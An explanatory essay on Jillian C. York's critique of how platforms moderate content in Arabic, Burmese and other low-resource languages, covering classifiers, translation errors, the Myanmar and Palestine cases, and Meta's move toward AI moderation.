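# Jillian C. York on unequal content moderation across languages and the Global South

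## Jillian York and how platforms moderate many languages

Jillian C. York is an American writer and activist who directs international freedom of expression work at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US non-profit that campaigns on digital rights. Much of her work concerns content moderation, which is how a social media platform decides which posts to leave up, show to fewer people or remove under its rules. York argues that the companies moderate many of their users' languages badly because they know too little about those languages and the places where people speak them.

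York came to the subject while living in Morocco. She studied Arabic at Al Akhawayn University in Ifrane and taught English in Meknès, according to *Jillian York*, an author page from her travel guide's publisher, Culture Smart!. She also kept a blog for friends and family at home, and found that nobody in Morocco could reach the platform that hosted it. In the Woodrow Wilson School's *Q&A* (2017), York traced her work to that episode and to the local bloggers she met afterwards. In 2008 she joined Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society. There she coordinated the OpenNet Initiative, a project that tracked how states filter the internet, according to her EFF staff biography, *Jillian C. York*. She moved to EFF in 2011. Her book *Silicon Values: The Future of Free Speech Under Surveillance Capitalism* (Verso, 2021) is mostly about companies and the few people in them who set the rules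 for everyone else's speech.

### One post, from rule to appeal

Platforms have long used spam filters and lists of forbidden words, but their heavier use of automation is newer. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a pair of posts for EFF, date this shift to 2017, when Facebook described its use of AI against extremist posts as "fairly recent", and to the 2020 pandemic, when companies had fewer human moderators at work and relied more on software.

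A hypothetical post shows where knowledge of a language matters. A student in Casablanca photographs a demonstration and uploads the picture with a caption in Moroccan Arabic and a few words of French. In the caption, the student complains about an insult that a passer-by shouted at them, and quotes it. The platform's rules forbid using the insult to attack someone but allow people to quote it in protest.

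US companies mostly apply one set of rules worldwide, while TikTok adapts more of its rules to each region, according to Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025). Their study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington non-profit, covers Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. York sat on its advisory committee. Worldwide rules have to be translated, and the translations have been poor. Reviewers for Internews' *Wait, Who's Timothy McVeigh?* (2023) checked Facebook's and YouTube's rules in four languages. In Facebook's Arabic rule against incitement, "calls" to violence had been translated as phone calls. The Amharic version was so bad that the reviewers had to consult the English to understand it. At the time, Facebook was available in 112 languages and published its rules in 76. Translation also causes problems for moderators. Some who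 had worked on Quechua posts told Elswah and colleagues how hard it was to apply a policy that they had received in Spanish, translated from English.

Once the student uploads the picture, software compares it with pictures the platform has already judged. It uses hashing, which turns an image or video into a string of characters so that a computer can recognise a copy without keeping the original. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, mentions PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid built in 2009 to find images of child sexual abuse. Comparing hashes requires no knowledge of Arabic, but if the person who judged the first copy misread the words on it, the software repeats the mistake on every later copy. Software also often misses small changes of wording that people notice easily. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022)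 gives the example of an image with a false health headline and a nearly identical image in which two altered words make the headline true.

The student's picture matches nothing, so the caption goes to a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples that scores how likely a post is to break a given rule. To build one, people read thousands of posts and mark each as hateful or not. The program finds statistical patterns that separate the two groups, then checks new posts for them. At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, a second system uses the score to decide whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human. Kayyali describes a common arrangement for hate speech in which a middling score sends the post to a reviewer and only a very high one removes it automatically.

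The quality of that score depends on the people who labelled the examples. If they marked every example containing the insult as hateful, the student's complaint will score as hateful too. York and McSherry, drawing on the Center for Democracy & Technology's work, point to inconsistent and inaccurate labels in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, which they attribute partly to companies hiring too few annotators who speak the languages. Other software may also guess the caption's language or translate it before the classifier scores it. In interviews for *Think Outside the Data* (2025), 22 AI researchers and practitioners who work on the same four languages criticised poor language detection, biased machine translation, and models of "toxicity" built around Western ideas of what is offensive.

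Suppose the score is middling and a person reads the caption. Meta says it routes posts by language. According to its *People behind our review teams* (2022), a Tagalog post reported at midnight in the Philippines goes to a Tagalog speaker somewhere in the world, and posts from Mexico go to Mexicans rather than Spaniards. Any reviewer can handle nudity. Meta's *How review teams work* says reviewers may also get background on words that some speakers use as slurs and others use to empower themselves, which is close to what a reviewer would need to judge the student's caption.

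eTrade for all's *Content Moderation in the Global South* reports that the firms moderating content for platforms in the Arab world assign posts from any Arab country to any moderator, so an Egyptian may judge Tunisian posts or vice versa. One moderator there blamed most errors on a poor grasp of the language. In *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*, Chamisa (2026) describes Bereket Tsegay, a TikTok moderator who spent his working days watching videos he did not understand.

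Sometimes the reviewer sees only a translation. Facebook acknowledged in *Hard Questions* (2018) that it used translation companies for languages without round-the-clock cover. Lien and Vishwanath (2025) report in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* that a leaked document from 2022 shows the company running posts through Google Translate for English-speaking reviewers. They asked 88 Mandarin speakers in Taiwan to judge four borderline phrases from the document, and 175 people in the United States to judge the machine translations. The software had translated one phrase meaning "You go die" as "Monkey". Readers of the original were more likely to see a violation in three of the phrases, while readers of the English were more likely to see one in the fourth, which the software had translated as "Die loyal fans". Four phrases judged by lay people aren't enough to establish how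 often this goes wrong at Facebook, but the results show that a bad translation can hide abuse or suggest abuse that isn't in the original.

If the reviewer takes the caption down, the student can appeal. At Facebook the appeal goes first to the company's own reviewers, so the outcome again depends on whether one of them reads Moroccan Arabic. The next step is the Oversight Board, which the company created and which has the final say over individual posts. Lien and Vishwanath note that the board received nearly 400,000 appeals in 2023 and decided 53 cases, or about one for every 7,500 appeals. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, from March 2026, Meta promises that people will make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account, but makes no such promise about a single deleted post.

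### Why a language with millions of speakers can lack data

The student's Moroccan Arabic is one of the Maghrebi dialects, which have about 100 million speakers. Elswah and colleagues still classify these dialects as low-resource, meaning that they have little usable digital text or labelled data for training software. Tamil and Kiswahili, with roughly 80 million speakers each, are also low-resource, as is Quechua, with 10 million.

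Part of the explanation is that a few languages dominate the web. English accounts for about 64% of websites, though only 16% of the world speaks it. Ten languages make up 82% of online content, according to Mukherjee and Mathew (2026) in *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap*. Developers collect most of their training text by scraping the web, which works well for English. For smaller languages, the scraped text is often machine-translated or in a different language from the one the detection software reported, as Nicholas and Bhatia (2023) explain in *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*. Someone then has to find and scan better texts, and hire and train native speakers to label them.

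Hardly anyone has a reason to pay for that. Nicholas and Bhatia call it a free-rider problem because any company can use text on the open web, so one that pays to improve it gets no advantage over its rivals. Universities don't fill the gap either. Of 5,290 papers that the main scholarly association for language technology published between May 2022 and January 2023, 27 named German in the abstract, and English was the only language named more often.

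Moroccans and Tamils write a great deal, but much of it is on the platforms themselves, where outside researchers mostly can't get at it. Many of the specialists in *Think Outside the Data* complained about this lack of access. The companies could in theory train models on their users' posts, but that raises legal and privacy problems.

The little data available is split among dialects. A word may be harmless in one part of the Maghreb and carry another meaning elsewhere, and a model trained mainly on the dialect with the most text will apply that dialect's meanings to all of them. People also mix French, English or Spanish into their own language, sometimes within one sentence. A program that has to label a mixed caption as either Arabic or French may lose part of it whichever it picks. Users who distrust the software also swap letters or insert emojis to get past it, so spellings keep changing.

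Newer systems get around the shortage by drawing on English. Companies used to train a separate classifier for each language and each kind of harm. Many now adapt one large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, to moderate dozens of languages. Such a model can connect the Turkish words for rain and umbrella even if they never appeared together in its training text, because it has learned to link each to its English counterpart. These links to English can also cause errors. Nicholas and Bhatia give the example of the Basque word *uso*, "dove", which Basque speakers often use as a homophobic insult. A model that has learned from English to associate doves with peace may fail to flag it.

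Meta says that its latest systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. This large expansion is probably a real gain for languages that previously had no classifier. But the figure measures only coverage, not how often the systems make mistakes in any one language. Outsiders have trouble measuring those error rates because, as Mustafa and Wu (2026) point out in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, the standard safety tests for language models still assume English and a few other languages with plentiful data.

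### Two classifiers and 100,000 posts

Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that get flagged. When a platform acts on its flags, low precision means it removes or restricts posts that the rules allow (over-enforcement), and low recall means it leaves up posts that the rules forbid (under-enforcement). A system can have both problems at once.

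Suppose a platform removes every post its classifier flags, and 300 of 100,000 posts in one language are hateful. A weak classifier catches 150 of the 300, so its recall is 50%. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,700 posts, or about 997. The platform therefore removes 1,147 posts, 87% of them by mistake, and leaves half the hateful posts up. In another language with the same mix of posts, a better classifier catches 240 of the 300 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about 100 posts. Here 29% of removals are mistakes and 60 hateful posts remain. Under the same written rules, users of the first language lose about ten times as many legitimate posts.

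The weak classifier is still 98.9% accurate, if accuracy means the share of all 100,000 posts it sorts correctly. A program that flagged nothing would score 99.7%. Kayyali warns that a platform can tell a lawmaker its classifier is "99% accurate" without saying which measure it is using, and the warning matters a lot when hate is this rare.

The platform could adjust the weak classifier's threshold, the score at which it acts, but doing so has a drawback. The two middle rows of the table give further invented figures for the same classifier.

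| Classifier | Hateful posts caught (of 300) | Legitimate posts removed | Removals that are mistakes | Hateful posts left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 150 | 997 | 87% | 150 |
| Weak, higher threshold | 75 | 199 | 73% | 225 |
| Weak, lower threshold | 225 | 3,988 | 95% | 75 |
| Better | 240 | 100 | 29% | 60 |

A higher threshold spares more legitimate posts but leaves more hate up, and a lower one does the opposite. No setting of the weak program in the table matches the better one on either count. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would require "much higher confidence" before its filters took posts down. That change may do little harm in languages with a good classifier, but it could leave most of the hate up in languages with a weak one.

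Better training data makes the weak classifier more like the better one and reduces both kinds of error. Good human review also helps. Suppose reviewers who know the dialect check all 1,147 of the weak classifier's flags and judge 95% of them correctly. The platform then removes about 50 legitimate posts instead of 997, and still takes down roughly 142 of the 150 hateful ones. Reviewers who can't read the posts and in effect toss a coin would remove about 499 legitimate posts and 75 hateful ones. Mistakes would still make up 87% of removals, the same share as without review, and half of the flagged hateful posts would stay up.

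Neither group of reviewers sees the 150 hateful posts that the classifier missed unless a user reports them. A reviewer who knows the dialect can then remove the reported posts too. Because Meta trains its software on reviewers' decisions, a correct ruling on the student's caption could help the next person who quotes an insult to complain about it, but a careless ruling would train the classifier to repeat the mistake.

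## York's case: Myanmar, Arabic and two kinds of error

York has built the case gradually since 2018, starting with how little companies know about the places they govern. In *Does social media bias in content moderation exist?*, published in *New Internationalist* in September 2018, York described platforms led by corporations with "minimal interest or knowledge of the realities on the ground". One example is Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which for years restricted searches about sexual health throughout the Middle East, although only a handful of governments there censored the subject. A Microsoft employee told York this was a "market-based decision". York thought the marketing team had treated the whole Arab Middle East as one place and catered to its most restrictive part. Microsoft eventually limited the restrictions to Saudi Arabia.

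York argues that this ignorance affects who makes the decisions and what the software learns. In *Jillian C. York Thinks Fighting Censorship Needs Platform Accountability*, an interview about *Silicon Values* for the podcast Reimagining the Internet, York complained that Facebook's idea of diversity was to find an Ivy League graduate with the right ethnic background and install that person in a region. York wanted people who had grown up and worked there. York made a similar point about software in a February 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, *The moderation of extremist content is prone to error, causing real-world harm*, arguing that a classifier inherits its company's idea of what counts as extremist. The complaint York made in 2026 with Corynne McSherry, a colleague at EFF, about poor labels in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili also concerns what the software learns.

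York then argues that the mistakes fall on people already at risk. In 2018 York wrote that bias can further marginalise groups that face persecution offline, many of whom went online because they had nowhere else to gather. By July 2026 York and McSherry had concluded that such failures are "a predictable consequence" of using automated systems to make complex judgments about language and culture at scale.

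If the failures are predictable, a company can't excuse each one as an isolated mistake. But scale alone would make mistakes predictable in English too. York accepts this, and said in the interview that platforms with billions of users might never get moderation right. The argument explains *unequal* moderation only if companies also know some places less well than others, and if that difference affects how often they make mistakes.

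### Who says what about money

Many critics think companies know some places less well because they spend less on them. York says this only in general terms. In the interview, York said that companies weren't investing enough to get moderation right and that, as York understood it, Facebook's regional offices lacked resources and control over decisions. None of York's texts from 2018, 2022 and 2026 compares spending on English with spending on other languages.

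That comparison comes from others. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked internal documents, told the US Senate that 87% of Facebook's spending against misinformation went on English, which only 9% of its users spoke. Creevy (2021), in *To mitigate disinformation, think global and act local*, reports that figure and the testimony of Sophie Zhang, another former employee, who told a British parliamentary committee that the company explicitly put the United States and Western Europe first. In Rest of World's *Facebook is bad at moderating in English. In Arabic, it's a disaster* (2021), Marwa Fatafta of the digital rights group Access Now argued that users' safety and freedom of expression depended on the company's market interests. Haugen's figure is the most specific of these claims, but it covers only spending against misinformation, and most of York's examples concern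 hate speech or terrorism.

### Myanmar

York's 2018 article opens with a manual that Facebook used to train moderators. The manual included a photograph of monks in red robes standing among heaps of bodies, captioned as a slaughter of Muslims by Buddhists in Burma. The next slide had instructions to treat the picture as a newsworthy exception for victims of violence in Myanmar. The monks were actually Tibetan, and the photograph showed the aftermath of a 2010 earthquake in China. It had circulated online for some time as false proof of killings in Myanmar. York accepted that the manual's author might have made an innocent mistake, but thought it a serious one for a company that was so rich and claimed to be fighting fake news.

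The photograph is good evidence that someone who wrote rules for Myanmar didn't know the country, and that nobody who did know it had checked the manual. It doesn't show that Facebook wrongly removed anything, because moderators who followed the slide would have left up a false and inflammatory picture.

The staffing record is stronger evidence. Reuters reported in August 2018 that only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 spoke Burmese. In 2018, after the Myanmar army's persecution of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, Facebook pledged to recruit 100 native speakers. It also removed several top military officials from the platform, which York thought raised complicated questions about how companies should treat state actors. The Associated Press (AP) reported in *How Facebook's language gaps muzzle political speech* (2021), published by Dawn, that Facebook had not revealed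 which of Myanmar's many dialects the new moderators covered. Facebook admitted in internal reports that it had failed to stop hate speech against the Rohingya.

Myanmar is therefore mainly a case of under-enforcement. With two Burmese speakers, Facebook could hardly have reviewed more than a small fraction of what people reported, so the shortage almost certainly made matters worse. It is harder to say how much worse, because Facebook also missed a great deal elsewhere. In *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, Kissane quotes one of Haugen's disclosures to US regulators, according to which the company removed as little as 3–5% of hate speech. Facebook had publicly boasted of finding over 90% proactively, but that was a share of only the hate speech it had identified. A comparison with a well-staffed language in the same years would show how much of the failure in Myanmar came from the shortage of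 Burmese speakers.

### Satire, Syria and a shared database

York's 2022 essay is about over-enforcement, particularly of rules against terrorist content. In 2017 an Emirati journalist posted a picture of Hassan Nasrallah, then leader of the Lebanese party and militia Hezbollah, with a rainbow Pride flag laid over it. Facebook's rules allowed satire, but it removed the picture because it showed a designated terrorist. Documents leaked around the same time showed that moderators had to remove images supporting, praising or representing terrorist groups and leave up neutral or critical ones. They had to memorise many faces and decide in seconds. York argued that a classifier would do no better unless someone had trained it to recognise the flag.

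Little in this case depends on reading Arabic. The joke relies on a face and a flag, and to understand it the reviewer needed some knowledge of Hezbollah and time to think.

Many platforms share hashes of images and videos they have labelled as terrorist material through a database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. If a member company adds a war crimes video by mistake, every other company that relies on the database may remove it too. York objects partly because governments disagree about what terrorism is, so the public has to trust the companies' definition. In 2022 the database also had no outside oversight, and York could not tell how many of its entries came from people and how many from software.

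York's largest figure comes from Syrian Archive, a group that preserves recordings of the war. It counted at least 206,077 videos documenting rights violations that became unavailable on YouTube between 2011 and May 2019. York uses the count to show how often companies remove documentation. Losing public access to this material is serious for investigators whatever the reason. But a video can also become unavailable because its owner deletes it, and York gives no breakdown by cause, so the count can't be used to work out YouTube's error rate.

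York's own account of the Syrian videos also suggests a cause other than language, since YouTube's policy changed while its understanding of Arabic presumably got no worse. In the interview, York recalled that YouTube at first loosened its rules to allow even beheading videos because it saw their value as documentation. As the Islamic State grew, the US government and then others pressed companies to do more about terrorism, and the companies reversed course and relied increasingly on automation.

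### What the 77% measures

York and McSherry open their second post of July 2026 with a much-repeated statistic. They write that documents Haugen leaked in 2020 showed Facebook's software for detecting terrorist content incorrectly deleting nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time.

The year is probably when the documents were written. *The Facebook Papers* (2021) dates them to late 2020; it was published by ISD, a research institute that helped the news outlet POLITICO review them. News organisations agreed to hold their stories until 25 October 2021, according to NBC San Diego. York and McSherry then describe the situation "five years later", which fits 2021.

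More importantly, the sources disagree about who made the mistakes. York and McSherry blame algorithms, and so do Lien and Vishwanath, who cite an internal document. But AP reported on 25 October that human contractors, mostly Moroccans who seemed to have overstated their language skills, were confused by some 30 Arabic dialects and flagged inoffensive posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. The original document may have counted decisions by software and reviewers together. If AP is right, the figure strongly supports York's point about local knowledge but is weak evidence against automation, which York and McSherry use it to criticize.

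The phrase "77% of the time" is also ambiguous. Suppose that 300 of 100,000 Arabic posts promote terrorism. If the phrase means that Facebook removed 77% of all the harmless posts, about 76,800 would disappear. Arabic was Facebook's third most common language, and its users would probably have left a platform that deleted three-quarters of their posts.

The figure makes much more sense as the share of flagged posts that were harmless, which would mean a precision of 23%. Out of 1,000 posts flagged as terrorist content, 770 would be harmless. In the invented example, those 770 would be less than 1% of all harmless posts. That error rate would still be terrible, especially for a journalist who writes about armed groups every day, but most people's posts would stay up.

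The 77% figure may also describe a single test rather than Arabic moderation as a whole. AP mentions a report in which reviewers wrongly flagged "a set of" posts in Egyptian dialect 90% of the time, and the 77% could come from a similar batch.

Other counts also suggest that Facebook often removed Arabic posts wrongly around 2021. AP also reports that, according to Facebook's internal documents, nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that were appealed were errors. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025) used 448 deleted Arabic posts to study how Arab users perceive Facebook's moderation. More than half of the posts should have stayed up, according to the University of Edinburgh's *deleted Facebook posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules* (2025). Those posts concerned the 2021 violence in Israel and Palestine, so they aren't typical of Arabic Facebook, and people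 who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't. None of these figures shows whether Facebook did better in English.

Other details from the leak are better evidence about language than the 77%. Facebook's Casablanca office claimed in a survey that it could handle every dialect, but according to another document, its staff commonly handled posts from outside the Maghreb when they were not supposed to. Iraq had the region's highest volume of reported hate speech, and reviewers' knowledge of Iraqi dialect was "close to non-existent". In Afghanistan, Facebook had no list of local slurs to build filters from, and people had to report hate speech through menus in English. These gaps let abuse through and also caused wrongful removals.

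### The review that Meta commissioned

The most thorough investigation of the Arabic complaints covers May 2021. During protests in East Jerusalem and an 11-day war in Gaza that month, Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were suppressing their posts. Meta commissioned Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), an organisation that advises companies, to investigate. The Oversight Board had also called for an independent review of Arabic and Hebrew moderation. BSR interviewed staff and affected people, examined individual cases and analysed Meta's internal data, and published its findings in September 2022.

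BSR found over-enforcement and under-enforcement in both Arabic and Hebrew, but Arabic had more over-enforcement per user. Hebrew had more under-enforcement, largely because Meta had no classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff in the weeks before the crisis. The number of posts to review rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language. A wrongful removal could also leave a "strike" on a user's account and reduce the reach of later posts, and the strike stayed if the user didn't appeal.

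These findings support York's claim that mistakes hurt people already at risk. Palestinians could lose their posts in Arabic while hostile posts in Hebrew stayed up. BSR also found that Meta had missed incitement against Israelis in Arabic, so under-enforcement harmed Israelis too. According to the Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users*, BSR found no intentional bias but "various instances of unintentional bias".

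The Hebrew result is hard to explain by money alone. AP called Israel a lucrative source of advertising revenue and the only country in the Middle East where Facebook had a national office. Yet Meta had built a hostile speech classifier for Arabic but not for Hebrew. The classifier made Meta more likely to act against Arabic posts, rightly or wrongly.

BSR could not say what the right rate of removal would have been in either language, because nobody knew how much rule-breaking content there was in Israel and Palestine. Meta had no measure of under-enforcement. BSR suggested that classifiers might make more mistakes in Palestinian Arabic and that posts might have gone to reviewers who didn't know the dialect, but it presented these as possible causes for Meta to investigate.

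Meta (2022) agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four more, was still studying six, and declined one. By then it had launched a Hebrew classifier and begun experimenting with software to identify Arabic dialects, so that posts could go to reviewers who understood the dialect. It also said that publishing its reply was not an admission that BSR's findings were correct. In an October 2024 letter, which appears in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), civil society groups told the company that it had done too little about the excessive removal of Palestinian content. Meta (2025) issued its final update on the recommendations that December.

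### What fluent reviewers would fix

If Meta's Arabic moderators and software understood every dialect perfectly, the Casablanca mistakes would mostly disappear, and reviewers would catch more of the abuse in Iraqi Arabic. But a Lebanese user who praised Hezbollah's record in parliament could still lose the post, because Facebook's rules in 2021 forbade praise, in any language, of groups on its list of dangerous organisations.

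Such a removal isn't strictly over-enforcement, since the rules forbid the post. It also wouldn't count towards the 77% if Facebook measured mistakes against its own rules. BSR recognised both kinds of harm in a passage that Lawfare quotes, attributing the harm to Arabic speakers partly to how Meta interpreted its legal obligations and partly to mistakes. It said Meta's software flagged so much more Arabic than Hebrew mainly because of those obligations and because Meta had no Hebrew classifier.

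It is disputed whether US law requires such strict rules. Soon after the news site The Intercept published Facebook's secret list in October 2021, EFF argued that companies were confusing hosting a group under US sanctions with letting ordinary people praise or discuss it. Hosting such a group may carry some legal risk, but EFF cited lawyers at the Brennan Center, a US legal institute, who say the law doesn't forbid companies from letting people praise or discuss one. The recommendation that Meta declined was to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should apply to social media. Meta said that it relied on its own lawyers and would not pay for legal guidance for other companies.

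The rules apply in every language, but they affect some speakers more than others. Hezbollah has seats in Lebanon's parliament and Hamas governed Gaza, so people there have everyday reasons to mention them that most English speakers don't. York objected in the interview that by following US terrorism lists, platforms were "picking and choosing winners" in Lebanese politics. This supports York's broader complaint that companies impose American judgments on the world, but it isn't evidence that they lack language skills, because the objection would apply even if Facebook had excellent Arabic reviewers.

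Strict rules and poor local knowledge can also make each other worse. Meta punished breaches of its terrorism rules more severely than hate speech, so a reviewer who misread a dialect could do more damage under those rules. During the May 2021 crisis, Instagram hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results. Facebook blamed its algorithms, according to AP, but BSR traced the block to a contractor's employee. While copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, the employee added the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques to the blocklist, and Meta had no check to catch the mistake.

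## What York proposes and who disagrees

In July 2026, York and McSherry made eight recommendations, six for companies and two for lawmakers. The recommendations include regular checks on outside contractors, like the one whose employee blocked #AlAqsa.

They want software to help human moderators, not replace them. A classifier can flag posts and pick out the most urgent ones, while people interpret context, handle sensitive cases and improve the system. Users who think a company wrongly removed their post should be able to appeal and explain the context, and a human should decide the appeal promptly. Software could still flag the Casablanca student's caption, but a person would make the final decision.

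Figures that EFF took from Facebook's August 2020 transparency report suggest why appeals matter. In the first quarter of 2020, Instagram users appealed about 8,100 removals of alleged terrorist content. Instagram restored 500 posts after an appeal and 190 without one. In the second quarter, when the pandemic had severely limited appeals, Instagram removed more than 380,000 such posts and restored 70. Facebook also had very few appeals that quarter, but it restored 533,000 posts in the same category on its own initiative, so a company can evidently find many of its own mistakes without appeals, although it isn't required to look for them.

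Three more recommendations would give outsiders better information. Companies should explain when and how they use automation, and should regularly assess how their moderation affects human rights and publish the results. They should also audit their automated systems for bias, with particular attention to low-resource languages, marginalised communities and conflict zones.

The audits matter most for York's argument, because a good average can hide poor moderation in one language. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision worldwide at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026. If 2% of Facebook's removals were in a language where only half of them were correct, the average would still be 91% as long as about 92% were correct in all other languages.

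Under the recommendations, lawmakers should avoid laws that require automated moderation, openly or in effect. A one-hour deadline for removing posts, for example, would leave little time for anyone to read them. Policymakers also should not dictate a platform's technical and design choices to favour or disfavour particular speech.

Only the recommendation on audits mentions languages, and none explicitly requires moderators to speak them. York and McSherry rely for that requirement on the Santa Clara Principles, an older document that they urge companies to commit to.

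### The Santa Clara Principles

The Santa Clara Principles are a civil society standard for transparency, notice and appeal in content moderation. York and McSherry write that the principles were "first outlined in 2020", but the first edition appeared in 2018. Raicu, Suzor and colleagues (2018) trace that edition, *Santa Clara Principles 1.0*, to a workshop in Santa Clara, California, on 2 February 2018. They proposed it publicly on 7 May. It covered numbers, notice and appeals, and included no requests concerning moderators' languages.

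EFF and 13 other organisations wrote the second edition of the Santa Clara Principles after consultations in 2020 and 2021. The principles allow companies to use automated removal only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in its quality and accuracy. A principle on cultural competence requires the people who decide cases and appeals to understand the language, culture and political context of the post. Under the principles, companies should also publish how their moderators are distributed by language and region, and how the accuracy of their software differs between languages.

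Such figures would settle much of the argument about unequal moderation, but the standard is voluntary. Twelve large companies, including Meta, have endorsed it since 2018. EFF wrote in 2020 that only Reddit had fully implemented it, and in January 2025 EFF was still asking how many moderators Meta had for each language. The standard also sets no number for "sufficiently high", so each company can decide when it has reached that level.

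### From a temporary measure to a permanent one

York and McSherry were less willing to accept automation when the pandemic began. In an April 2020 post for EFF, they wrote that automation "barely works at all" for some languages. They wanted platforms to promise publicly that they would restore and expand human review once the crisis eased. They gave YouTube and Twitter some credit for restraint. YouTube would issue strikes only when highly confident of a violation, and Twitter would not permanently ban anyone based on automation alone.

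By July 2026, York and McSherry had concluded that automation was permanent and that the remaining question was under what conditions companies should use it. They accept that it can spare moderators some horrific material, although the people who train the models have to look at similar material. They think models might become accurate enough to reduce both wrongful removals and disinformation, but say "the jury is still out".

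York and McSherry still want transparency and human appeals, but they no longer demand that companies return to the old arrangement. They seem to have dropped that demand in response to what companies did rather than to new evidence of accuracy, since neither 2026 post cites a test in which software improved in a low-resource language.

### What counts as local expertise

A moderator who understands a post can still be unfair to its author. York's examples in the 2018 article include Moroccan secularists, who had complained for years that Facebook was biased and suspected that its moderators came from one particular group. York could not check this because companies kept their moderation practices secret.

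The same article describes a dispute over the Lebanese band Al-Rahel Al-Kabir. The Middle East branch of iTunes had left out five of the band's songs, which mocked religious fundamentalism among other things. Apple blamed Qanawat, a distributor based in the United Arab Emirates, and promised to work with another company and add the songs. Qanawat presumably understood the lyrics, which may be why it dropped the songs. Bing's search restrictions, by contrast, came from ignoring local differences.

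Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's earliest content rules, recalled a related problem in a Harvard talk that appears in Iyer's *Transcript* (2024). When Facebook first tried to outsource nudity moderation to India, the rules listed particular things to remove and then added anything else that was sexually explicit. The moderators began deleting photographs of people kissing and holding hands, because their idea of what was sexually explicit differed from Facebook's.

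A company therefore needs people who know the local politics as well as the dialect, and who come from more than one side of local disputes. It could ask reviewers from different communities to judge the same sample of posts separately. This could reveal persistent disagreements, such as over posts on religion, that counting its Arabic speakers would not. Auditing vendors, as York and McSherry recommend, might have caught Qanawat's decision before the band had to petition Apple.

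### Fewer mistakes, then fewer moderators

Meta's January 2025 policy starts from a view York shares, that automated systems remove too much. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, when the company was removing millions of items a day. Meta switched off some error-prone systems while it worked on them, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review. It also relied more on user reports for less serious violations.

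The reported results are impressive. Mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025, while most kinds of forbidden content stayed about as common as before. However, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives Instagram's worldwide precision as just over 87% for that quarter, and it has since improved to 92% in mid-2026.

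FIRE, a US free speech group, supported the changes because it expects that automated flagging will always produce false positives, making human review critical. EFF was also encouraged at first, but then it read Meta's new hateful conduct rules, which allowed people to call others mentally ill because of their sexual orientation. On 9 January EFF admitted that responding to "essentially a marketing video" had been a mistake. It still thought fewer automated removals and more staff for appeals were good ideas in theory, provided that Meta also paid for qualified moderators outside the United States and in languages other than English.

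That condition matters because the halving of mistakes applies only to the United States. Relying on user reports also works badly where the reporting menus are in English, as they were in Afghanistan in 2021.

In March 2026, Meta announced another change to its methods (Meta, 2026). Over the next few years, it would rely less on outside moderation firms and more on advanced AI, which it would deploy only once it consistently outperformed current methods. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta's other examples concern scams, impersonation and stolen accounts. None of the examples compares languages or involves hate speech or terrorism, the subject of most of York's cases.

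Current methods are also easy to beat in some places. If the reviewers barely know Iraqi dialect, a model could do better than them and still make many mistakes.

The change may be moving faster than the announcement implied. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. In Meta's internal tests, the models caught 10% more violations than people and made 13% fewer errors, a real but modest improvement.

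The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year, though the company denies that cost is the reason. One insider said the models still removed or hid harmless posts and there was too little oversight for such a quick change. The models also learn from human reviewers' past decisions, including the mistaken ones.

The co-chairs of Meta's Oversight Board take a position between Meta's and York's. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues think the new models could improve moderation in low-resource languages. They ask Meta for regular audits and published tests of how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones, which is close to what York and McSherry recommend.

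### The case for replacing human judgment

Willner makes a more fundamental argument for language models. Willner said at Harvard that the root of the problem is that people are bad at sorting posts into categories, though companies may well be greedy, indifferent or malicious too. Moderators can't keep a long rulebook in mind through a thousand decisions a day, and they get tired and bored. Facebook once asked 12 full-time employees with a year's experience to decide separately which images of suspected child sexual abuse to report, and they agreed only about 40% of the time. Traditional classifiers imitate decisions like these, including the inconsistencies.

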